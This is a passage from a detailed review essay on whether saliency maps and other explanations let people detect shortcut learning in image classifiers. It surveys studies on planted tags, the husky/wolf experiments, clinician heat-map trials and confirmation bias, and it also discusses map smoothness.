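The networks do best with the disc and little better than chance without it, and the SHAP maps also highlight the disc. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma pictures, the AUROC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. The network had apparently learned that a large disc means glaucoma, although size alone is not a sign of the disease. A map centred on the disc would look right to any eye doctor and would not reveal this mistake.

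The experiment changed the size of the cut-out but not of the disc itself. A network trained on whole photographs never sees a cut-out, so it may not have learned the same rule. The lower score for the rectangle, 0.64, also suggests that the shape of the cut-out helped the disc-only network.

### Pooling maps over a dataset

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) interviewed staff at a company that analyses videos of drivers. The staff found individual heat-maps useful for seeing why the system had wrongly detected a smile, but the head of AI thought that maps added up over many videos contained little information. That makes sense if the maps were added pixel by pixel, because the mouth's position in the frame varies.

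The Segment Attribution Tables of Hinns and Martens pool the scores by named part instead, so all mouths count together wherever they appear. Besides the watermarked zebras, they tested the tables on a public dataset of human actions whose training pictures link each action to one setting, such as climbing to rock walls and diving to water. The dataset's designers chose these links deliberately, so the shortcuts fall somewhere between planted and natural.

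One network learned from the original pictures and another from a more varied mixture. Rock and water ranked high in the first network's tables. In the second network's tables, they generally became less important and the person became more important for all three actions shown. Still, the person ranked first in only one of the six tables. Comparing the networks is more informative than reading a single table, but the second network also received randomly cropped and flipped pictures, which may explain part of the change.

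Hinns and Martens criticise Pfau's approach for tracking one suspected feature and giving a number that means little on its own. Their own tables rank many parts against each other, but someone still has to name the parts. For their ImageNet tests, they asked ChatGPT for twelve parts likely to identify each class, then edited the lists. Such a list for "dog" would include ears and paws but probably not a breeder's logo.

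Averaging removes only errors that vary from picture to picture. If an attribution method gives every pale watermark too much credit, the watermark will rank high in the table no matter how many pictures are averaged. The table would contain the same mistake as a single map but look more authoritative.

### Discoveries without a denominator

Maps rarely provided the first clue in these cases. DeGrave and colleagues suspected the COVID-19 data because of how other teams had assembled it, and Pfau and colleagues knew about the ink from earlier work. The clearest exceptions are the horse tag and the aeroplane borders, where a map or group of maps revealed something nobody was looking for.

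Many suspicious maps never get a proper test. *Attention Consistent Longitudinal Medical Visual Question Answering Guided by Vision Foundation Models* (2026) presents a system that answers questions about medical images. It praises the system's maps for their "exceptional interpretability" but also says that the model may be using highlighted areas outside the anatomy as a shortcut. It leaves further constraints on the model's attention to future research and reports no test that covers those areas, so the highlights could be a real shortcut or an artefact.

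The published record also can't show how often maps work. Researchers have good reason to publish a map that exposed a shortcut, but little reason to publish one with a bright corner that turned out to mean nothing. Shortcuts that nobody notices don't appear in any paper. Suppose the literature contained ten discoveries like the horse tag. The same ten papers would exist whether 12 or 1,000 of the inspected models contained shortcuts, but maps would have exposed most of the shortcuts in the first case and only 1% in the second.

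## Whether people can find a shortcut they were not told about

An experiment can measure how often people miss a shortcut, which published discoveries don't show. Researchers plant a shortcut in a model, show the model's explanations to people who know nothing about it, and count how many reject the model. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) starts with an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and hasn't been told that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

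### A tag, some stripes and a blurred background

The researchers used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag "MGH".

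A network can ignore a signal that its training data offers, so they measured reliance directly. If $j$ is the class whose training pictures carried the signal, then

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{answer with signal} = j \;\big|\; \text{answer without signal} \neq j\big)$$

If a network places 200 unmarked X-rays in age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as shortcut models, while clean models had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The score is calculated without saliency maps, so the researchers could use it to check the maps independently.

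### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

They compared maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images and close to 0 for two images of random noise. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Some comparisons use an ideal map, which marks the planted signal and nothing else. These are the results for SmoothGrad:

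| What they compared | Hand, tag | Knee, tag | Dogs, tag | Hand, blur | Knee, blur | Dogs, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: shortcut model's map of a marked picture, and the ideal map | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Unknown signal: both models' maps of an unmarked picture | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| False alarm: both models' maps of a marked picture | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
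| False alarm: clean model's map of a marked picture, and the ideal map | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 | – | – | – |

Someone who already suspects the tag can find it in the shortcut models' maps, but it shows up almost as well in the maps of clean models. For dogs, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.73 for clean models and 0.76 for shortcut models; for knees, it was 0.48 and 0.49. Clark and colleagues found the same pattern with watermarks, but their clean networks may have been reacting to the unfamiliar mark. That explanation is weaker here because the tag hardly ever changed the clean models' answers, though it may still have shifted the scores behind them.

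Guided backpropagation, whose maps barely change when the model's weights are scrambled, scored highest on the known tag, at 0.76 to 0.88. It also gave the strongest false alarms, at 0.61 to 0.81. None of the four attribution methods scored above 0.35 on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The figures for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of unmarked pictures don't reveal the tag. But the two models' maps clearly differed, since 0.33 to 0.41 is weak resemblance on the paper's own scale. The shortcut may not explain all of this, because Woerl and colleagues found large differences even between networks trained on the same pictures. Comparing two clean models would show how much of the difference comes from the shortcut.

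They also tested two explanations that aren't saliency maps. With TCAV, a person supplies a concept by collecting pictures that share something, such as a tag or a wrist. A simple classifier finds the direction in the network's internal activity that sets those pictures apart, and TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a step in that direction. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it struggled with the blur. When they tested only parts of the hand and wrist, the shortcut and clean models gave statistically indistinguishable results. Software that cuts pictures into segments could in principle propose the concepts instead, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed on the stripes and the blur.

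The other explanation ranks the training pictures by their influence on the network's error for one test picture. For a shortcut model and a tagged test picture, more of the top-ranked training pictures carried the tag. To find the shortcut, an investigator would have to choose a tagged test picture and then notice what the top-ranked pictures had in common. One common quality check, the share of top-ranked pictures from the correct class, improved in shortcut models, so it could give an investigator false confidence.

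### Why false alarms matter as much as misses

A method that marked the bottom right corner for every classifier would never miss the breeder's logo. Researchers who counted only misses would therefore rank it first, even though it would be useless.

Suppose 100 teams each inspect one classifier, and ten of the classifiers use a logo in the corner of the image as a shortcut. The saliency maps show a bright corner for nine of those ten, but also for 45 of the 90 classifiers that don't use a shortcut. Of the 54 teams that see a bright corner, 45 will then search for a fault that doesn't exist. After a few such searches, a team could reasonably stop investigating bright corners, and it would then miss the next classifier that does rely on a logo.

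A false alarm can also hide a real fault. If a network relies on a blurred background but its saliency maps highlight a harmless tag, an engineer may erase the tag from the training pictures and retrain. The highlight disappears, which gives the engineer a reason to stop looking even though the network still relies on the blur.

### Two hundred people, some of them warned

Similarity scores can't measure how people would interpret the maps, so Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one about potential spurious signals. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives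 the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the shortcut model, and only when they had been warned what might be wrong and the signal was visible. SmoothGrad's median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, with or without the warning.

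"Ineffective" may be a little strong for the maps. Unwarned people who saw them rated the shortcut model one point below the clean one, while people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. That gap might help someone choose between two classifiers. But the animal rescue charity has only one, and a rating of 3 from someone who has seen only that classifier hardly shows that they found the shortcut. The medians are also coarse. Warned participants without any explanation preferred the shortcut model to the clean one, which is hard to explain except by chance or better-looking predictions.

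Willingness to deploy a model is also an imperfect measure of whether someone has noticed a fault. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) describes pilot studies in which people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo's participants may likewise have noticed the signal and decided it didn't matter.

### A trained classifier as the reader

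Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, accept that people may struggle but ask whether the explanations contain the information at all. They object that Adebayo's measures use different units for different types of explanation and can't identify a worthless one. To demonstrate the second problem, they made maps of pure noise. On the measure for unknown signals, where lower is supposed to be better, the noise scored 0.996 and a set of ideal maps scored 0.991. The measure may have failed because similarity scores can be close to 1 for any two faint images.

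Their alternative replaces the person with a second classifier, which sees one explanation at a time and has to say whether it came from a shortcut model or a clean one. With enough training, the second classifier's average loss $\ell$, measured in bits, should approach

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(\text{maps from shortcut models},\ \text{maps from clean models})$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the two kinds of model produce maps with the same frequencies, and 1 if no map could come from both. The classifiers were rarely good enough for this approximation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

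They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. They planted three signals, which were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and faint noise over the whole picture. For each signal they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones. They then trained the second classifier on integrated gradients maps from 70 of each and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each.

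| Planted signal | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, unmarked pictures of other classes | 3dshapes, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% |

The maps therefore contain information about the shortcut, even when the shortcut is noise, which has no particular location, and even when the picture has neither the signal nor the class that goes with it. On 3dshapes, the second classifier was almost perfect on those unrelated pictures too. Cardozo and colleagues judge that nothing in those maps would alert a person to the shortcut, but they didn't test any people.

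The limiting factor may be the reader rather than the map, but the second classifier had advantages that no engineer has. It learned from the correctly labelled maps of 140 models, and every shortcut model in its training set used the signal it later had to detect. The signal was "unknown" only in that nobody described it. The warned participants in Adebayo's study received much less help. With the same training and feedback, people might also learn to recognise the maps of shortcut models, at least on dSprites.

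It is also unclear what the second classifier recognised. A network that learns an easy shortcut may learn less about shapes, and its gradients could be weaker or noisier everywhere. The second classifier could detect that general difference without locating the stripe. Its scores held up when the researchers varied the models' architecture and training procedure, which makes some accidental explanations less likely. Training it on stripes and testing it on squares would better match the engineer's situation.

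To train such a classifier, the charity would need dozens of models that use the breeder's logo and dozens that don't, so somebody would have to suspect the logo first. Anyone who suspects it can instead compute Adebayo's spurious score by pasting the logo onto images of other animals, which requires only one model and an afternoon's work.

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise that needs far fewer models. Their method, OSCAR, tests for shortcuts linked to an attribute such as a patient's sex, which a network can detect in a brain scan although doctors generally can't. It compares the saliency maps of three models: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute itself. It divides each image into regions, ranks them by average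 attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. If the tested model uses the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's.

Some resemblance is innocent, since any two models may rank the middle of the brain above the empty corners. A partial correlation removes what both rankings share with the balanced model's. Writing $T$ for the tested model, $A$ for the attribute model and $B$ for the balanced one, the standard formula is

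$$r_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}$$

If the ordinary correlations are $r_{TA} = 0.6$, $r_{TB} = 0.5$ and $r_{AB} = 0.4$, the partial correlation is about 0.50, so most of the resemblance remains. Achara and colleagues tested photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, and report that their correlations were stable between training runs and varied with the strength of the link in the training data. The user doesn't have to know where the shortcut is or what it looks like, but must name the attribute and have enough labelled pictures to train the other two models.

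### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known evidence that explanations do help people comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

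Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled pictures as huskies or wolves. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that approximates the model near one picture with a weighted sum and shows the regions with the largest weights. They answered the same questions again.

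| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group. Students might have noticed the snow anyway when they looked at the same ten pictures a second time, after answering questions about how the classifier worked. Almost half had already noticed it from the pictures alone.

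*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the husky experiment with 242 people and much better controls. Each person saw only one type of map or none. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps. The model was wrong on half of the pictures, so anyone who just named the animal would score 50%. One control group saw maps of what tends to draw people's attention, which contain no information about the model.

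| Map shown during training | After 5 pictures | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Uninformative map | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Plain gradients | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion (covering parts in turn) | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

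Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave statistically significant improvements. This is good evidence that maps can teach people a model's bad rule. Participants had to predict new answers, so merely liking an explanation did not improve their scores. The results for the uninformative maps also count against the idea that any colourful picture makes people pay closer attention.

In a second experiment by Colin and colleagues, maps helped people learn how a network distinguished two families of leaves. In a third, on ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, no method helped. Scores on a standard deletion test of faithfulness didn't predict which maps would be useful, and the relation may even have been slightly negative.

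### What made the snow easier to find

Snow covers much of a picture and is easy to name, so people can almost read the rule from a map that highlights the ground instead of the animal. With the foxes, a map may highlight the ears of both animals without showing what about the ears matters. Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A blurred background presents much the same difficulty. *RoentMod* (2025) likewise says that heat-maps can find visually apparent shortcuts in medical models, but that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand.

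The husky studies also showed people the most revealing pictures. Ribeiro's students saw both kinds of telling mistake among ten pictures, and the classifier had mislabeled half of Colin's pictures. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of photographs, ten chosen at random will include two or more mistakes only about 9% of the time. The signal may also be rare. A logo that appears on 2% of pictures will be missing from a random ten about 82% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues advise people using maps to confirm a shortcut to choose pictures that contain the suspected signal and to explain the class associated with it. The husky studies met both conditions, but an engineer who doesn't suspect a shortcut could meet them only by luck.

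The studies also asked participants different questions. Ribeiro's students had to say how the classifier told wolves from huskies, and Colin's participants had practised working out a model's rules before they began. Both tasks suggest that there is a rule to find. Adebayo's participants had to say whether they would recommend a model, which a person can do after glancing at some correct predictions. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of the behavioural effects of saliency maps, found benefits more often in tasks about the AI than in tasks about the image. The results depended heavily on what researchers compared the maps with, while features of the explanations had surprisingly little effect.

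Two other studies from 2025 come close to Adebayo's design but give participants more information. In *Do Explanations Expose Bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) had 40 people compare LRP maps from face-recognition networks in 32 trials. One network was trained on balanced data, which gave participants a sound model as a reference. Two were trained on data in which either light-skinned or dark-skinned people appeared only from the front. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked the spurious concepts in several models, so they knew what kind of fault to look for. Sourget and colleagues see the same reliance on prior knowledge in automatic methods for detecting bias, which often cover one type of bias that someone must already know about.

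Saliency maps should also be compared with simpler ways of inspecting a model. Sixt and colleagues invented two block-shaped animals that differ in leg position, and trained a network that also relied on colour and, to a lesser extent, on the shape of the blocks. They asked 240 people which of five named attributes mattered to the network. People who saw only a grid of pictures sorted by the network's output were right 81% of the time. Those who saw how pictures changed as the network's answer changed were right 84% of the time, which was not significantly better. People who saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions, were right 32% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When the whole animal was highlighted, they couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or posture mattered.

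Even with the grid, only 59% correctly judged that colour mattered. Many participants expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture. One reasoned that colour couldn't matter because both kinds of animal came in blue. Most participants who reasoned this way missed the colour bias.

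## Why smooth maps invite confirmation bias

People who read saliency maps can accept an idea because the picture seems to fit it, and a smooth map on the expected object makes that easy. Sixt's participants did the reverse, rejecting an idea because the pictures didn't seem to fit it.

### How a reassuring map ends the search

Suppose someone at the animal rescue charity opens the smooth map of the brown dog. She already expects a dog classifier to use the dog, and the warm patch on the head and chest matches that expectation. She immediately thinks the classifier must have recognised the muzzle, but she has supplied that reason herself, since the map contains only pixel scores. Because it feels like an explanation, she closes the file without checking the corner. If she had opened the fragmented map instead, she would probably have called it noisy and tried another method.

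Either reaction might be sensible alone, but together they mean that no map could have made her doubt the classifier. She treats a patch as evidence for the classifier and blames specks on the saliency method. She is like the person in the number puzzle who tests only 8, 10, 12.

The patch is much weaker evidence than she thinks. Suppose the method puts a patch on the dog for 95 of every 100 sound classifiers and for 85 of every 100 that rely on the logo. If she thought a shortcut was 10% likely, the patch should lower her estimate only to about 9%.

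Some research on AI advice fits this account. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which participants decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. They used the AI's explanations to justify what they had already decided, but kept their decisions when the explanations contradicted them. The paper also cites a study in which people agreed more with an AI that made human-like mistakes than with an equally accurate one that made strange mistakes. A smooth map over the wrong evidence is arguably a human-like mistake, though neither finding is about the shape of a saliency map.

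Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) provide a more direct example in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*. They showed people blurred photographs with Grad-CAM maps and later revealed the sharp originals. One participant praised a misleading map for making the picture clearer, then saw the original and noticed that the highlight was in the wrong place. Another criticised a good map for highlighting the wrong thing until he saw that the picture showed a dog. Zhang and colleagues attribute such misjudgements to confirmation bias. These are only anecdotes, but both participants changed their opinion of the map when their belief about the picture changed.

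### Carter's warning

Carter and colleagues object to attribution methods that steer maps towards what people think a classifier ought to use. If a classifier relies on pixels that mean nothing to people, a faithful map has to look meaningless to them too. A method designed to produce sensible-looking maps may produce one anyway, and its users will think the classifier works as intended.

The logic is hard to fault. Its practical importance depends on how often classifiers rely on such pixels, and class information leakage makes the evidence from Carter's dotted pictures less certain. A nonsensical map also doesn't prove that a classifier relies on such pixels, since saturation and gradient noise produce nonsensical maps too.

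Their results also suggest that people who dismiss very small fragments as noise miss a mild warning that the network's answer may be wrong. On CIFAR-10, the sets of pixels that were enough for a confident answer were smaller when the network misclassified the picture than when it was right. One would expect the reverse, because the networks were less confident about the pictures they got wrong, which should leave less room to remove pixels.

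### Choosing methods by their looks

Researchers can also select for reassuring maps without meaning to. Smilkov and colleagues chose SmoothGrad's noise level partly by judging which maps looked best. Designers of mask methods add a total variation penalty, and the ROAR and ROAD benchmarks tend to give blurrier maps higher scores. Each of these choices may be justified, but they all favour compact shapes.

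Suppose a researcher tries eight settings of a method on the breeder's classifier. Three settings produce specks, some of them on the logo, and five produce a neat patch on the dog. If the researcher publishes only the neatest map, readers won't know that three settings highlighted the logo or that the researcher chose the map from eight.

Zhang and colleagues build the expected appearance into the training of the network. When they blurred a photograph of a man with a fish, an ordinary network's map for "fish" moved from the fish to the man. They acknowledge that such maps truly reflect the model's reasoning but say that they conflict with users' expectations. So they train a new network on blurred pictures with two penalties:

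$$L = L_y(y, \hat{y}) + \omega_M L_M(\tilde{M}, \hat{M})$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second, weighted by $\omega_M$, penalises differences between the new network's map $\hat{M}$ of the blurred picture and the ordinary network's map $\tilde{M}$ of the sharp one.

Thirty-two people marked the parts of each sharp photograph that mattered for its label, then rated how well each map represented the label from 1 to 10, a measure the paper calls truthfulness. For blurred photographs, the map of the sharp original scored 7.83 on average. The new network's maps scored between 6.00 and 7.21, depending on the amount of blur, and the ordinary network's maps of the blurred photographs scored between 3.05 and 4.98. People gave the lowest "truthfulness" scores to maps that, according to the paper, reflected what the network was doing.

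The new network also classified blurred pictures better, and its maps may describe that network accurately. But the method treats the ordinary network's maps of sharp photographs as correct. If one of those maps omitted a logo, training would teach the new network to omit it from its maps too.

*On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) uses the same standard. Thirty-three participants from two German universities marked where they saw things such as a snake or the Virgin Mary in seven paintings. They then ranked maps from seven methods by how well the maps matched those marks. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM generally ranked highest, and Grad-CAM was near the bottom.

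A map can place higher in this kind of ranking by repeating viewers' mistakes. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked two other mourning women as the Virgin Mary. A map that also highlighted those women would have matched their marks better than a correct one. Schneider warns that a legible map can be deceptive and may have more to do with what people want to see than with the model's understanding.

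### Smoother maps and higher ratings

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured people's preferences directly. They compared plain gradient maps from three kinds of network: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training to make it more resistant to adversarial perturbations, and one with adversarial training and an added layer that blurs its internal feature maps. They did not blur the finished maps.

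Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision saw maps of 20 pictures from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), without knowing which network had produced which map. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map was enough to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained and smoothed |
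|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Network's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students, who hadn't been told the networks' accuracies, had the least trust in the classifications of the network that made about half as many mistakes as the others. This shows that a tidy map can raise trust in a network that is wrong more often on ordinary pictures. Almost all of the increase in trust came with adversarial training, and the extra smoothing added only 0.06.

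The students' comments suggest that they judged the maps by how well they fit the object they expected to see. They called the ordinary network's maps too noisy, complained that the adversarially trained network's maps missed structure around the object, and praised the smoothed network's maps for matching the object better.

But the study doesn't show that this preference was a mistake. The three networks worked differently, so their maps may have looked different and still each been right about its own network. There was also good reason to trust the adversarially trained networks in some settings. When an attacker altered the CIFAR-10 pictures, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 4.8%, while the smoothed network still got 53.9% right. To show that smoothness misleads people, an experiment would have to give them smooth and scattered maps of the same network, with a planted shortcut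 that only some of the maps reveal.

### Belief in wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring errors. The researchers showed people a photograph with a heat-map or another explanation of a network's prediction, but hid the name of the class. People then said how confident they were that the prediction was right. Each version of the study had 50 participants recruited online. Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produced heat-maps. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the picture, so its map directly shows what it counts.

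| Method and photographs | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, bird species | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, bird species | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

For Grad-CAM maps of birds, people's belief in a prediction barely indicated whether it was right. If half of a network's predictions are right, a prediction that these participants believed has only a 52% chance of being right. People also believed most of BagNet's wrong predictions, even though its maps come straight from its own calculation, so a faithful map doesn't keep people from believing a wrong answer.

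Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the name fits loosely. They deliberately chose bird species that most people can't identify and hid the class names, so participants had little prior belief to confirm. The study also had no group without explanations, and some people may tend to say that a computer is right with or without a heat-map. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) raises the separate objection that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and such ratings vary a lot from person to person.

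In the Grad-CAM studies, people's confidence had almost no correlation with how well the map covered the object. This counts against the idea that people trust a map because it covers the object they expect. The correlation may have been weak because the task was to judge the bird's species, and a map that highlights the bird fits any species equally well. The studies also had no very scattered maps for comparison, since Grad-CAM maps are all fairly smooth. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that better coverage always increases trust.

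### Confirmation bias, automation bias and trust

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, can look the same as confirmation bias. Suppose a vet thinks an animal in a photograph is a fox. If the classifier also labels it a fox, both biases lead the vet to accept the label. If the classifier labels it a dog, automation bias leads the vet to accept the label and confirmation bias leads the vet to reject it. An experiment can separate the two biases only if it records or changes what people believe beforehand and includes cases where the classifier's output contradicts that belief.

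General trust is different again, because it is an attitude towards machines and not a belief about a particular case. For example, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* describes an experiment in which some participants watched a video about the strengths of medical AI and others watched one about its weaknesses. The videos could change how much participants trusted AI, but gave them no opinion about any particular mammogram.

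The largest of these experiments with medical heat-maps mainly concerns automation bias. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from ordinary models and from deliberately biased ones, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heat-maps on the chest X-rays.

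| AI advice | Change in accuracy without heat-maps | Change in accuracy with heat-maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat-maps offset only 2.3 points of the harm from biased models, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial is compatible with a modest benefit but rules out anything close to a full recovery.

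The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, with heat-maps that highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density. The clinicians could see this sign that something was wrong and still became less accurate. Deference to the model or a failure to understand the maps could explain this, but a reassuring match with their expectations can't. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. The baseline came from other patients' cases, so we don't know which clinicians already suspected pneumonia before seeing the prediction.

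An explanation can also mislead some people even when the average error doesn't rise. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations based on example images reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not significant. Some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without them.

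Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Heat-maps and similar methods were often associated with better opinions of the AI, but their effects on decisions and on automation bias were less clear. They call the evidence methodologically fragile. The findings are consistent with people liking maps more than they benefit from them, but don't show that confirmation bias is the reason.

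### Pathologists who gave their own estimates first

Rosbach and colleagues did record prior beliefs. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate beside each image.

For every additional point between the AI's number and an expert's earlier estimate, the expert's final answer was 0.61 points further from the AI's number. But an unbiased expert who always splits the difference could produce a similar pattern. If the earlier estimate is 40% and the AI advises 50%, the final answer is 45%, 5 points from the advice. If the AI advises 80%, the final answer is 60%, 20 points from the advice. The slope is 0.5, even though this expert treats agreeable and disagreeable advice alike.

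Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and estimated how much weight the experts gave to each number.

| AI's estimate compared with the expert's first estimate | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 percentage points | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| More than 15 points away | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The experts gave the AI more weight when its estimate was close to theirs, which is consistent with confirmation bias. The close cases were limited to those where the expert and the AI were both wrong in the same direction, which is the dangerous kind of agreement. The distant cases had no such limit, so the two sets differed in more than distance. Giving less weight to distant advice can also be reasonable, because a number far from a competent person's estimate is more likely to be a mistake.

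Half of the estimates had a ten-second timer. Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but the experts relied more on the AI and the link with their earlier estimates weakened. People may defer to the AI when they have less time to defend their own opinion.

The study is only indirectly relevant to saliency maps. The AI's explanations were example cells and coloured dots marking the cells it had found, not heat-maps, and the experts' beliefs were about the tissue, not what the model ought to use. Zhang's and Schneider's studies are closer in both respects, since participants marked the parts they thought important before judging saliency maps. But participants were asked how well the maps fitted the label or their own marks, so they had good reason to prefer maps that matched those marks.

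The design of *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* could help connect the two kinds of study. Participants tried to recognise genetic syndromes in 18 photographs of faces and rated their confidence. They then saw each photograph again with an AI's prediction, and one group also saw saliency maps. Comparing cases where the prediction matched the participant's first diagnosis with cases where it didn't would show whether the maps make people more or less willing to change their minds.

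None of these experiments randomly varied what people believed about the model and then showed them smooth and scattered maps of known faithfulness. There is some evidence for the individual steps in the mechanism, but the claim that smoothness itself strengthens confirmation bias is still only a plausible inference.

### What can be said for smoothness

A defender of smooth maps has several good arguments. One is stability. If two photographs look identical and get the same answer for the same reasons, their maps should look alike too. Bhusal and colleagues analyse this for a one-layer model $f(x) = H(\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $w$ holds the weights and $H$ is a smooth function. The gradient map is $\phi(x) = H'(\langle w, x\rangle)\,w$, and for a nearby picture $x'$

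$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \;\le\; \sup_z |H''(z)| \;\lVert w \rVert^2 \;\lVert x' - x \rVert$$

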